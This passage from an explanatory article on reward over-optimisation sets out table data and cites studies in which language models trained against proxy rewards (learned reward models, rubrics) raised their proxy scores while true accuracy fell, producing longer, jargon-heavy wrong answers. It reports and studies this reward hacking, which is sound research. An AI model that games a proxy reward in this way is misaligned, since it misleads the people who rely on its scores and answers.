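| Reference | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

As β decreases, the proxy reward keeps rising, but acceptability peaks and then falls below the reference model's once β is under about 0.008. Testing the proxy on the reference model's outputs would give little warning of this, because the proxy misorders only about 4 per cent of pairs drawn from that model.

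Gao and colleagues measured this effect in learned reward models in 2023. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes, they optimised policies against reward models of different sizes, scored the results with a separate reference reward model, and tracked the gap between the two models' scores as the policy moved away from its starting point.

The same pattern appears in more recent measurements with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on rewards based on written grading criteria instead of a learned reward model. In a medical task, the proxy score and a separate "gold" score rose together until about step 240 of training, when the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent. By step 600 the proxy score had reached 72 per cent and the gap between the two had grown from 29 to 44 points, so the gold score had fallen to about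 28 per cent. The drop was larger in a science task, where the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

The decline can also start almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. By the end of training, the model's answers had changed from right to wrong on 141 of 320 test questions, and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

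The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007. If that figure described whole responses to the test questions, accuracy could not have moved by more than about 6 percentage points. It is more likely to be an average per token, which can be small even when long answers change a lot. A developer who relies on a KL limit for protection needs to know whether it is measured per token or per response.

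*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, DPO and selection among sampled responses, and argues that stronger optimisation systematically pushes a policy towards flaws the proxy can't detect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) is more cautious, citing work showing that true reward can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. In the example with three outputs, the size of an error is a poor guide to its effect. Raising the middle output's reward from 0.48 to 0.60 would slow the early improvement but could not reverse it, whereas the later collapse happens entirely because the worst output scores 0.02 higher than the best.
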